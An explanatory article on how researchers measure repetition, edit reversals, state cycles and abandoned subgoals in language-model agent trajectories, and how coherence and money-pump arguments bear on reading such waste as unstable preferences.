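# Measuring plan thrashing and self-undoing in agent trajectories

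## What does it mean for an agent to thrash or undo its own work?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained to produce text, chooses a series of actions to finish a task. The agent may search a folder of code, edit a file, run a command or click through a web page, and it receives the result of each action before choosing the next. On long tasks, agents often repeat or undo their own work. An agent might add ten lines to a file and delete them a little later, repeat a search, or drop a half-finished plan and then resume it. Software engineers have long called the worst of this thrashing, which means switching back and forth between plans or versions without net progress. Researchers now count such behaviour, mostly because it wastes time and money. The same counts might also show whether an agent has stable preferences, though it is much less clear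 that they are good evidence of this.

### Agents and their records

A model only produces text. A surrounding program, the scaffold, gives the model its instructions, carries out the tool calls it writes, passes back the results and starts the loop again. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. The scaffold can also affect which edits a count includes. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.7 in two scaffolds. The model made 37.0 percent of its edits with the scaffold's own editing tool in a generic scaffold, and 92.4 percent in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming. Counting only the edits made with that tool would miss most of the model's edits in the generic scaffold but few in Claude Code.

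A trajectory is the ordered record of an agent's actions in one run, what each action returned, and any reasoning the agent wrote. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, write it as a list of pairs, T = {(a₁, o₁), …, (aₙ, oₙ)}, where step t pairs the action aₜ with the observation oₜ that it returns. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, include the reasoning in their definition but leave it out of their trajectory graphs because they found pieces of free-text reasoning hard to tell apart. Badertdinov and Golubev do not inspect the reasoning. Measures that leave out the reasoning describe what an agent did, and evidence about why it did so has to come from elsewhere.

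The state is the condition of the environment at a given step, which for a coding agent is roughly the contents of all the files in the project. An observation is the part of the state that the last action returned, such as forty lines of one file or the output of a test. *TIDE* (2026), a framework for diagnosing how agents use their steps, describes the distinction using a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting with incomplete information. The model has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a set of observations O, and a transition function F: S × A → S that gives the next state from the current state and action. The agent receives observations, which may leave parts of the state hidden. Two different states can therefore produce the same observation, as when a test fails with the same message before and after an edit. An agent's closing message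 can also be wrong about the state. In Anthropic's example, an agent writes that it has booked a flight while the airline's database holds no reservation.

Trajectories usually record the actions and observations but not the states in between, so a researcher who wants the states must rebuild them. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) describes a method that replays the recorded edits one at a time on the original files and discards the run if the result differs from the patch (the set of changes) that the agent submitted. For the benchmark described below, 96.7 percent of the trajectories passed this check. But the method replays only calls to structured editing tools, which some agents hardly use. Badertdinov and Golubev found that GPT-5.5, in the generic scaffold, made 69.0 percent of its edits through short Python scripts and 0.5 percent through the editing tool, so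 replaying tool calls would recover very little of such a run.

### What SWE-bench Verified asks of an agent

A large share of the published counts come from one benchmark, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented as a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a real issue, a bug report or request on the code-hosting site GitHub that the project's developers later resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must edit the code to resolve the issue.

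A grading program then runs two sets of tests on the result. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed on the old code and must still pass, which guards against a fix that breaks something else. A run counts as resolved only if every test in both sets passes. The agent does not see the grading tests, but it can run the project's existing tests and write its own, typically a small script that reproduces the bug.

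SWE-bench Verified has become a worse measure of skill. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. Reviewers found serious faults in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4 percent of these tasks. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, could also reproduce the original fix or details of the task text for some tasks, which means the models had seen this material in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

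Both defects carry over to the study of thrashing, in ways that are easy to miss. A faulty hidden test can turn a sensible run into a nominal failure, which muddies any comparison of how agents behave in failed and in successful runs. And a model that remembers the repair has less need to try alternatives, so detours may be rarer on these tasks than they would be on unfamiliar code. (Nobody seems to have measured by how much.)

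The benchmark's verdict also doesn't show how the agent reached its result. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs on the same task. Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6 finished in 10 steps without a failed action. OpenCode, another scaffold, with the model GLM-5 took 49 steps, including several stretches of failure and recovery. Both runs count as resolved and get the same score.

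### Four families of measure

Researchers who study the route itself use four families of measure.

- Action repetition is the number of steps whose action, or whose action and observation together, already occurred earlier in the run.
- State cycles are returns to a state that the agent had left, whatever actions led back there.
- Edit churn and reversals concern the text of the files: churn compares all the lines added and deleted during a run with the lines that differ at the end, and a reversal is an action that cancels the effect of an earlier action by the same agent.
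- Subgoal abandonment is the dropping of an intermediate aim, such as reproducing a bug, before the agent reaches it.

The families overlap, but some behavior fits only one. An agent that runs the same test command after every edit repeats an action many times but may never return to an earlier state. Another could return to an earlier state without repeating an action, by retyping a file's old text.

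All four apply to a single trajectory. They differ from variation between runs, which appears only when the same agent attempts the same task several times. The literature also calls this variation "incoherence". *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's error into squared bias and variance, and defines "error-incoherence" as the share due to variance. An agent could score high on variance without thrashing if it chose one repair in half of its runs and a different repair in the other half, and kept to its choice within each run. An agent could also take the same pointless detour in every run, which would add no variance.

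### A twelve-step run

The following invented run is short enough to count by hand. An agent has to repair one file. Version A is the original. Version B is A plus fix 1, which adds 10 lines, and version C is A plus fix 2, which adds 12. The agent can run tests 3 and 7 itself; they are not the hidden grading tests. All other tests pass in every test run.

| Step | Action | Observation | File version afterwards |
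|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the file | Text of version A | A |
| 2 | Run the tests | Test 3 fails | A |
| 3 | Apply fix 1 | Edit succeeds | B |
| 4 | Run the tests | Test 7 fails | B |
| 5 | Remove fix 1 | Edit succeeds | A |
| 6 | Apply fix 2 | Edit succeeds | C |
| 7 | Run the tests | Test 3 fails | C |
| 8 | Remove fix 2 | Edit succeeds | A |
| 9 | Read the file | Same text as in step 1 | A |
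| 10 | Apply fix 1 again | Edit succeeds | B |
| 11 | Run the tests | Test 7 fails | B |
| 12 | Submit version B | Run ends | B |

A trajectory would not normally include the last column, so a researcher would have to reconstruct it by replay. The table also doesn't show whether the run is resolved. If test 7 belongs to the hidden PASS_TO_PASS set, version B fails.

On a quick reading, this looks like dithering. The agent applies fix 1, removes it, tries fix 2, removes that too, rereads a file whose text it already had, and returns to fix 1, even though it had seen the tests fail with fix 1 at step 4. They fail the same way at step 11. The agent then submits a version it had earlier discarded. Someone looking for unstable preferences could read a ranking into every edit: B above A at step 3, A above B at step 5, and B above A again at step 10. This closely resembles circular preferences,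 in which an agent ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A.

But a careful programmer could leave exactly the same log. Only test 3 fails on version A, so it presumably exercises the bug. Fix 1 makes test 3 pass but makes test 7 fail. It makes sense to remove fix 1 before trying fix 2, since with both in place it would be hard to tell which of them caused the next result. Test 3 still fails with fix 2, so the programmer removes that too and rereads the file to check that nothing was left behind. The programmer then has to choose between the original bug and the test 7 failure. The test 7 failure might well be preferable, for instance if that test checks old behaviour that the issue asks to change.

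On this account, the agent's ranking changed only because its evidence changed. Fix 2 was an untried alternative at step 5 and had failed by step 10. The relevant kind of preference instability is a change or cycle in the agent's ranking that no new information explains, and steps 4 and 7 both supplied new information. I don't think this account is conclusive, though.

The agent gains nothing from step 11 unless the tests give different results on identical code, and it never tries to amend fix 1 so that test 7 also passes.

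Some real trajectories resemble each reading. Liu and colleagues show one in which DeepSeek-V3, running in the SWE-agent scaffold, edits a file at step 14, meets test failures at steps 15 and 16, and restores the original at step 17. They classify this as an inefficient pattern called EditReversion, but reverting a change that broke the tests is normal good practice. Kim and colleagues describe a GPT-5 run that is harder to defend. The task concerned two-digit years in web dates. The agent found the right file and rewrote the right lines at turn 22, then rewrote them again at turn 28. Two more edits failed because they tried to replace text that its earlier edits had already changed. Its final patch altered an unrelated file and kept none of this work.

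Automatic rules have trouble with borderline cases. Liu and colleagues accept that going back to an earlier phase of work, such as from testing to editing, can be a normal part of solving a problem. Their rule treats a return as normal if the last action before it succeeded, and attributes it to poor reasoning or poor use of tools if that action failed. In one DeepSeek-V3 run, the rule flagged a return to editing that came straight after a test had shown the bug was still there. The earlier edit was wrong, but going back to the code was the right response to the failed test, and the agent eventually fixed the issue.

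*TokenEconomizer* (2026), a method for limiting what coding agents cost to run, uses a second language model to judge whether an agent is stuck or still making progress. When a simple rule detects a possible loop, this judge receives a digest of the last 24 actions. Its instructions describe being stuck as "repeating the same kind of edit, test, or failure" without getting closer to passing tests, and they give changing failures as a sign of progress. The twelve-step run fits both descriptions, because the failing test changes at every test run, from 3 to 7, back to 3 and to 7 again, but only two failures ever occur. The digest leaves out file contents, so it would probably show the judge that the agent edited the same file at steps 3 and 10, but not that it made the same edit.

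The agent's written reasoning, if there is any, could help explain step 10. A note that fix 2 had failed and that fix 1 at least cures the reported bug would support the programmer's reading. A note that proposed fix 1 as a new idea would suggest that the agent had lost track of steps 3 to 5, perhaps because the scaffold had replaced the older part of the record with a summary to fit the model's input limit (context compression). And if the model was about equally likely to choose either fix, the randomness in how it generates text could have led it to choose one at step 5 and the other at step 10. The twelve rows in the table would be the same in all of these cases.

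## Why would unstable preferences show up as wasted steps?

The idea that unstable preferences cause waste is older than language models. Its best-known illustration in writing about AI comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whom Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, quotes in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A traveller prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. Whichever city the traveller is in, they would rather be in another, so they take a taxi there. After three rides, the traveller has paid three fares and is back in the starting city, with the same reason to leave.

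Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an agent with circular preferences among Memphis, New York and Chicago. The agent keeps travelling in a circle, using up time and energy without ever improving its position by its own standards. Other agents have an incentive to find and exploit circular preferences, but the agent wastes resources even before they do.

An agent that keeps switching between two versions of a file looks a lot like this traveller. Under certain assumptions, an agent with stable preferences provably never returns to a state it has left. But coding agents break most of those assumptions for ordinary reasons, so the proof is mainly useful for listing other possible explanations for a return.

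### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one, ending where it started but with less money. Yudkowsky's example is a diner who prefers pineapple to mushroom on a pizza, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny for pineapple instead. The diner then accepts a free trade of pineapple for onion, and another of onion for mushroom, and ends up with the original slice and one penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy because another strategy (keeping the first slice) does strictly better.

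Economists have put a number on the loss. They usually see what people buy and not what people prefer, so they infer one from the other: a shopper who buys bundle x when bundle y would have cost no more has revealed a preference for x over y. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measured how much money one could extract from a shopper whose revealed preferences form a cycle. For bundles x₁, …, xₘ bought at prices p₁, …, pₘ, their Money Pump Index is

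MPI = Σ pᵢ · (xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁) / Σ pᵢ · xᵢ

Here p · x is the cost of bundle x at prices p, and the last bundle in the cycle is followed by the first. The numerator adds up how much more the shopper paid each time than the next bundle in the cycle would have cost. The denominator is the shopper's total spending on the cycle.

Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives an example. At one set of prices, a shopper pays 11 for bundle 1 when bundle 2 would have cost 8. At another set of prices, the same shopper pays 9 for bundle 2 when bundle 1 would have cost 7. The differences are 3 and 2, a total of 5 out of the 20 spent, so the index is 0.25. A trader could collect the 5 by buying bundle 1 for 7 and selling it to the shopper for 11, then buying bundle 2 for 8 and selling it for 9. Kader then adds a third purchase, which creates a longer cycle with an index of 7/35, or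 0.20, so a longer cycle does not necessarily have a higher index.

Echenique and colleagues call the trader "a fictional character" and use the pump only as a unit of measurement. They applied it to the food purchases of 494 American households between 1991 and 1993. Of these, 396 had at least one cycle, but the index was typically only about 6 percent of food spending, or $12.80 a month. They could not rule out that the shoppers were perfectly consistent and that errors in the recorded prices created the cycles, though their test is conservative and tends to miss real inconsistencies. The recorded state of an agent's environment is also an imperfect measurement, so cycles in trajectories call for the same caution.

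How severe a cycle appears also depends on the index. Echenique and colleagues construct a cycle of three purchases that scores close to the maximum on their Money Pump Index but counts as negligible on the older Afriat efficiency index. Afriat's index depends on the smallest adjustment to the data that breaks the cycle at its weakest link, whereas the Money Pump Index adds up the losses around the whole cycle. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) argues that the amount of money extracted is a useful measure of how far a consumer departs from maximizing a stable utility function, a numerical score for how much the consumer values each outcome.

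Unstable preferences can waste an agent's resources without a trader to exploit them, because every step uses computing, money and time. If the agent leaves a state and later returns to it, it has used resources on the steps in between and has only what it had before. A rough counterpart of the Money Pump Index would be the resources used in all such loops, divided by the resources used in the whole run.

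### Why an optimal plan has no loops

The proof that loops are waste is short. Let s₀ be the initial state and aₜ the action at step t. The environment is deterministic, so the next state is sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, aₜ), where F is the transition function. The agent knows F, has a fixed utility U that depends only on the final state, and pays a positive cost c for every step. It may stop whenever it likes. A plan of n steps is then worth

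U(sₙ) − [c(a₁) + … + c(aₙ)]

Suppose a plan visits the same state twice, so that sᵢ = sⱼ for some i < j. If we delete steps i + 1 to j, the agent takes action aⱼ₊₁ from sᵢ, which is the same state as sⱼ. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, so the rest of the plan happens as before. The shortened plan reaches the same final state in fewer steps, so no optimal plan visits a state twice.

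In the twelve-step run, steps 1 to 9 begin and end with version A of the file, so all nine can be removed. Step 10 applies fix 1. Step 11 runs the tests, which leaves the file unchanged, so it can be removed too. Step 12 submits the result. Only steps 10 and 12 remain, so if every step counts equally, 83 percent of the run was waste.

The proof is about an agent that already knows what the file contains, what both fixes would do, and which outcome it prefers. Such an agent should apply fix 1 without reading the file or running any tests. The agent in this example didn't know those things, so it would be absurd to criticize it for reading and testing first.

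So when a real agent returns to a state, either one of the assumptions was false or the agent did not follow an optimal plan. This can happen in at least six ways.

1. The agent learned something, such as that fix 1 makes test 7 fail.
2. The agent forgot something. It may repeat an attempt because context compression removed the record of the earlier one.
3. The recorded state omits something that changed. The files may be identical while a database has new contents or a server has restarted, in which case the agent has not really returned to the same state.
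4. The agent made a mistake, or chose its action partly by chance. It can make an edit that it would not make on most tries, and then undo it.
5. The agent values the path or the timing as well as the result. For example, its instructions may require it to take a website offline for maintenance and then restore it.
6. The agent's preferences changed, or they are cyclic like the traveller's.

Only the last of these is preference instability. The others are common in programming, so a return by itself is weak evidence of unstable preferences.

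Some returns to an earlier state fit several explanations. A programmer who has written a new test for a fix will often remove the fix, check that the test fails without it, and put the fix back. The programmer learns whether the test catches the bug, but may also be following a project rule.

Planning errors can be systematic even if the goal never changes. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (2025) examines agents built from a model that predicts actions. Let p(a|s), called the prior, be the model's ordinary prediction of action a in state s, and let R = 1 mean that the run succeeds. The agent follows the policy π(a|s) = p(a|s, R = 1), so it chooses each action with the probability the model assigns to that action in successful runs. This policy picks actions suited to a future in which later choices follow p, but the agent's later choices will follow π. Improving the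 model's predictions does not fix this mismatch. For example, an agent might avoid a good route because a typical actor would get lost on it, even though the agent itself would not.

Such a policy also has no built-in penalty for detours. A run that wanders and then succeeds has R = 1, just like a direct one. An agent trained to imitate successful runs might therefore learn to wander while pursuing the same goal throughout.

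### Which policies are coherent?

John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, defines coherence without mentioning waste. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, a policy is a rule that gives the agent's choice in every state, and it is coherent if some value function fits it. A value function V(s, t) gives the best result the agent can still reach from state s at time t. At the final time it equals the utility of the state. At earlier times it must satisfy

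V(s, t) = max V(s′, t + 1)

where the maximum is over the states s′ that the agent can reach from s in one step. The value function fits the policy if the agent never chooses a lower-valued next state when a higher-valued one is available.

In Wentworth's example of an incoherent policy, an agent always swaps the item it has at time 1, even though it could keep it. It swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie. To fit these choices, the carrot must be worth at least as much at time 2 as the cookie, the pizza at least as much as the carrot, and the cookie at least as much as the pizza, so all three must have the same value. Wentworth also considers a stricter rule, under which an agent must choose at random between options of equal value. An agent that always makes these swaps breaks that rule, so no value function fits it. Under the looser rule, a function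 that gives everything the same value fits every policy, so coherence rules out no policy unless that function is excluded.

The three choices all happen at time 1 from different starting points, so a single run can contain only one of them. Suppose instead that one trajectory goes from cookie to carrot to pizza and back to cookie. If the agent cares only about having a cookie at the end, and swaps carry no penalty, this loop is as good as staying put, and an ordinary value function fits the run. The loop is a mistake only if each step is penalized. This could matter for coding agents, because an agent whose training rewarded the final patch and never penalized steps would have had little reason to avoid unnecessary ones.

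Incoherent preferences can also produce no loops. Wentworth and David Lorell give an example in *A simple toy coherence theorem*, in which every state is reachable from every other in one step and the agent always stays where it is. It turns down San Francisco if it starts in Berkeley, and Berkeley if it starts in San Francisco. Each city must then be at least as good as the other, and the same goes for every other pair of states, so only a uniform value function fits. Yet this agent would score zero on any count of returns or reversals, so a trajectory without them is not much evidence of stable preferences either.

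Wentworth and Lorell also prove that the policies which fit only uniform values are exactly those whose inconsistent choices link all the final states together. The proof involves no trades and no exploiter, but it requires the agent to see the whole state. They write that uncertainty about the current state "completely destroys the proof". A coding agent that has read only forty lines of one file has this uncertainty.

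Applying Wentworth's definition requires knowing what the agent would have done from other starting points. Tests that present a language model with the same choice in many different ways come closer to showing this than any record of a single run.

### States or whole histories?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has raised a more basic objection. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out his argument in two premises, that any behaviour maximizes some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. So a system that maximizes some utility function is not necessarily goal-directed.

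The first premise is true because we can assign a utility of 1 to the agent's exact history and 0 to every other history, so that whatever the agent did maximizes utility. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates this with a creature that just twitches on the ground, which perfectly maximizes a function that rewards it for twitching as it does. The traveller in the taxi also maximizes a utility function constructed this way.

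Richard Ngo works through the taxi case in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). An agent pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then Berkeley, and back to San Francisco. If its preferences are over states, and it could have stayed put, it has wasted $150. If they are over whole histories, it may have bought a round trip it wanted.

Ngo sees three problems with requiring preferences to be over states. First, nothing in the theory requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. Second, some sensible goals depend on a history rather than any single state, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. Third, nobody returns to exactly the same state. The traveller comes back older and with memories of the trip. Ngo thinks the memories have to count as part of the state, since otherwise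 an agent that visits a bad state to gain information and then comes back would be incoherent. But if they do count, no sequence of real choices can show a cycle. Ngo concluded that formal coherence is a poor predictor of real behaviour, and later added that he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful.

A more everyday reply to the taxi story is a commuter who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose. The commuter pays to travel between all three cities every week. This is reasonable because what the commuter wants depends on the day, and being in San Francisco on a Monday is a different option from being there on a Saturday.

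The same problem arises for trajectories. If the state includes the step number or the agent's full transcript, no state can repeat, so a detector for state cycles will never find any. If the state is only the text of the files, returns to an earlier state will be common, but some will be harmless because the agent came back knowing more. The choice of what to include in the state therefore partly determines what the detector finds.

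Wentworth answers the objection by saying that coherence is about whether an agent maximizes utility over something specific, typically states far in the future, rather than whether some utility function fits its behavior. If the utility function can depend only on final states, most of the tricks for making one fit stop working. A commenter on *A simple toy coherence theorem* objected that this begs the question, because coherence theorems are supposed to derive a utility function over outcomes from preferences, and this theorem starts with one.

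That is a fair complaint about the theorem, but it matters less for measurement. A benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified grades only the final patch, which is an independent reason to evaluate the agent by its final state. There is no reason to believe that the agent in the twelve-step run valued removing fix 1 and then reapplying it, even though one could describe the run that way. Real instructions do sometimes concern the path, as when a user tells an agent to ask before deleting anything. The rule then belongs in the objective, and an evaluator should not count the steps needed to follow it as waste.

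Another way to restore some content is to prefer simple utility functions. The function that rewards the creature for each of its twitches is a very long list. In 2024 researchers used this idea to define a coherence score for policies in small artificial environments. They compared two ways of generating a policy. One picks an action at random for every state, and the other picks a reward function at random and then a policy that is optimal for it. The coherence of a policy π is the ratio

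C(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random actions)

A policy that is optimal for many reward functions gets a high score. In a variant, only a few moves carry reward, which favours policies with simple goals. The probabilities behind the score are hard to compute directly, so the researchers trained a classifier to guess which method had produced a given policy. If both methods are equally common in the training data and the classifier gives probability q to the random-reward method, the score is C(π) = q / (1 − q).

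In environments with 10 states and 4 actions, the classifier's most useful clue was the number of states in which the policy stayed put. Policies that stayed put in more states were less likely to have come from a reward function. A second set of experiments used Taxi, a standard toy problem in which a taxi has to deliver a passenger. The researchers changed about 70 to 80 actions in well-trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and reported that the classifiers' ratings matched their intuition that such policies are less coherent. The score was not very robust. It rose with training at first but fell for agents trained for more than about 10,000 episodes, probably because the classifier was trained only on agents with much less training.

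The ten-state environments gave reward at every step and never ended, so a good policy finds a rewarding circuit and repeats it forever. Looping is wasteful only when the circuit is worth nothing. The method would also be hard to use on language models, since the number of possible states grows exponentially with the length of the text.

### Thornley's objection to coherence theorems

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley criticizes the whole tradition for claiming that certain theorems show that any agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. (Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.) Thornley checked the theorems usually cited for this claim and found none that states it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance, proves that an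 agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but it does not involve dominated strategies. Money-pump arguments do, but they need further assumptions about how the agent makes its choices. One critic replied that by this standard there are no impossibility theorems about voting either, since the assumptions of Arrow's theorem do not always hold. Thornley answered that he had taken his definition of a coherence theorem from earlier authors.

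The proof about deleting loops still holds. It assumes an agent with a fixed utility function and shows how that agent would behave, so it does not depend on any theorem that capable agents must have one. This assumption also limits the proof's use, because an agent without a fixed utility function need not be unstable.

Thornley's main example is an agent with incomplete preferences. Such an agent may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. If it were exactly indifferent, the added dollar would make it prefer the egg. An agent with incomplete preferences may swap the egg and dollar for the album, and later swap the album for the egg alone, ending up with something strictly worse than it had. Thornley points out that it can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned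 down. If the agent knows what it will be offered and can plan ahead, this rule never makes it act against its preferences.

In a coding run, A− could be the same version of the file as A, reached after several more steps. An agent with no settled preference between two versions might then switch from one to the other and back, wasting the steps in between, even though its preferences never changed and contain no cycle. Thornley's rule would stop this only if the agent remembers which versions it has turned down, and context compression can remove that information.

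## How is action repetition counted, and what causes it?

Repetition is the easiest of the four families of measure to count, because it needs only the actions and observations already in a trajectory. A researcher checks whether each step matches an earlier one. The count depends heavily on what qualifies as a match.

### What counts as a repeat

A rule for counting repetition can compare actions alone or actions together with their observations. Some rules compare only consecutive steps, and some count near-repeats, such as two searches that differ by one word.

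The twelve-step run, in which the agent tries two fixes and goes back to the first, shows how far these rules can disagree.

| Rule | Steps that match | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Same action as an earlier step | 4, 7, 9, 10, 11 | 5 of 12 |
| Same action and same observation as an earlier step | 7, 9, 10, 11 | 4 of 12 |
| Same action or same observation as an earlier step | 4 to 11 | 8 of 12 |
| Same action as the step just before | none | 0 of 12 |

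*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the third rule. The rule counts steps 5, 6 and 8 only because every edit returns the same short confirmation.

The second rule is stricter but still wrongly counts step 7 as a repeat. Test 3 fails there exactly as it did at step 2, so the action and the observation both match. But the file contained fix 2 by then, so the result was new information. A rule that also compared file contents would avoid this false positive. At step 10, the agent gets the same confirmation as it did for an earlier edit, but this is little evidence that the edit was pointless, because an agent edits a file to change it, not to read the confirmation. Step 11 is the clearest real repeat, since the agent had already run the same tests on the same code.

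Counting near-repeats requires either a similarity threshold or a judge that decides whether two items match. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried treating two observations as identical if their text was at least 90 percent similar, which raised the number of usable examples of repetition in one set of runs from 9,403 to 10,265. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a rule based on meaning. If an agent submits three or more answers without doing any other work in between, GPT-4o-mini decides whether the answers are equivalent, and the run ends if they are. Exact matching would miss an agent that kept submitting the same answer in different words.

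### AgentBench and the stuck detectors

Early work treated repetition mainly as a reason agents ran out of time. *AgentBench* (2023) tested 27 language models in eight environments and found that tasks most often went unfinished because the agent reached the limit on run length. It attributed this to agents that could not solve the task in time or that repeated themselves, but it did not count the repeats.

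In one of its examples, gpt-3.5-turbo had to find a bar of soap. The agent opened cabinet 1, found a cloth, closed the cabinet and tried to examine cabinet 2. The environment returned a message that cabinet 1 was closed, apparently because the agent was still standing in front of it. The agent apologized, opened cabinet 1 again, and kept repeating the cycle. It never used the command for walking to cabinet 2. GPT-4 used that command and completed the task.

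In this run, the agent seems to have repeated itself because it misunderstood what it had to do before it could examine a cabinet. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the first repeat came at the sixth action, when the earlier actions were probably still in the model's input. Chance didn't cause the repeat either, because *AgentBench* set every model to always choose the most likely continuation.

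Many scaffolds now check for repeated actions while the agent is working. OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* documents the rules of one open-source programming scaffold. The scaffold flags an agent as stuck after four identical action-observation pairs in a row, three errors in a row from the same action, or two different pairs that alternate for six or more cycles. It also compares the reasoning the agent wrote with each action, so an agent that repeats an action but rewords its reasoning each time might escape detection.

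Other stopping rules are similar. *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual agents, ends a run after five identical actions in a row, whatever they return. OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection* ignores differences in formatting but, according to its documentation, misses loops in which the inputs change. All these rules are strict because a false alarm would end a useful run, and none of them would stop the twelve-step run.

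Stopping rules can also distort the measured amount of repetition. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) reports that repeats made up 21 percent of one web agent's actions and 19 percent of another's. But the scaffold stopped either agent if it repeated an action more than three times on the same observation, which limited how many repeats the worst runs could add.

### How often agents repeat themselves

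Chen and colleagues, whose study dates from October 2026, use the rule that requires the same action and the same observation. Let aₜ be the tool call at step t and oₜ the observation it returns. A function κ removes differences in spacing and in the order of a call's arguments. The signature of a step is xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ), and the step is a repeat if its signature occurred earlier:

sₜ = 1 if xₜ = xᵢ for some i < t, and 0 otherwise

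A run loops if sₜ = 1 for at least one step, and the loop rate is the percentage of runs that loop. "Loop" is a strong word for this, since a hundred-step run in which the agent reread an unchanged file once would count.

Most of the experiments use CodeGym, a benchmark that turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves by calling functions. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, looped in 29.0 percent of runs when it could see its full history. The loop rate rose to 57.3 percent when the scaffold summarized the older part of any history longer than 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), and to 64.7 percent when the limit was 2,048 tokens. The share of actions that were repeats rose by a larger factor, from 6.6 percent with the full history to 24.8 percent with the 4,096-token limit.

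The effect of compression on looping varies between models. On the same tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate rose from 33.1 percent with its full history to 61.9 percent with compression, a factor of 1.9. The headline figure, a 2.9-fold increase, compares all the full-history runs with only those compressed runs that were long enough to trigger a summary, and longer runs loop more often anyway. Llama-3.1-8B looped about equally often with its full history (44.0 percent of runs) and with summaries (43.7 percent).

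Chen and colleagues also counted looser patterns of repetition in the Qwen3-8B runs, and compression had much less effect on these. Near-duplicates, such as calls to the same tool with slightly different arguments, made up 46.7 percent of actions with the full history and were more common in tasks the agent solved. Switching from one set of arguments to another and back within three calls, the pattern closest to thrashing, made up only 0.3 to 0.4 percent of actions, with or without compression.

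### Repetition in failed runs

Runs that loop fail more often than runs that don't. Chen and colleagues found this in all six Qwen3 and Gemini models whose failure rates they compared, each running with compression.

| Model | Failure rate of looping runs | Failure rate of loop-free runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61.1% | 36.5% |
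| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 11.7% |

*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025), an earlier study, found the same association in programming agents. It used 120 hand-labelled trajectories, 40 from each of three agents, and counted a repetition only when an agent took the same action twice in a row to no new effect, such as running a test again without changing the code. In RepairAgent, which used GPT-3.5, repetitions made up 5.3 percent of consecutive pairs of actions in successful runs and 11.3 percent in failed ones. The figures were 0.5 and 1.3 percent for OpenHands, and 0 and 7.3 percent for AutoCodeRover. Only about ten runs per agent succeeded, and AutoCodeRover averaged six steps per run, so its 0 percent is based on a few dozen pairs.

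Neither study shows that repeats cause failure, and Bouzenia and Pradel acknowledge this about their own. Hard tasks tend to make runs longer, which gives them more chances to include a repeat. Among the compressed Qwen3-8B runs, those that looped were on average 10.5 actions longer than those that didn't.

A result in *DeLoop* suggests that task difficulty explains part of the gap. With the full history, the odds of failure were 1.62 times as high in tasks with an exact repeat as in tasks without one. The ratio was 2.00 for repeated calls that gave the agent new information, so pure waste can't explain their association with failure.

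### The evidence for forgetting

Compression may cause the extra repeats by removing the agent's record of what it has done. To test this, Chen and colleagues rebuilt 300 histories from 253 CodeGym tasks, each history ending just before Qwen3-8B chose its next action. They made two versions of each history, one with the agent's most recent call and its result and one without them, and sampled the next action eight times from each version. The agent repeated the call in 3.3 percent of samples when the history included it and in 48.8 percent when it did not.

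This is good evidence of forgetting because both versions have the same model, task and point in the run. If the agent had repeated calls because it valued them, or because its ranking of the options had changed, it would have had the same reason to repeat them with the record in place.

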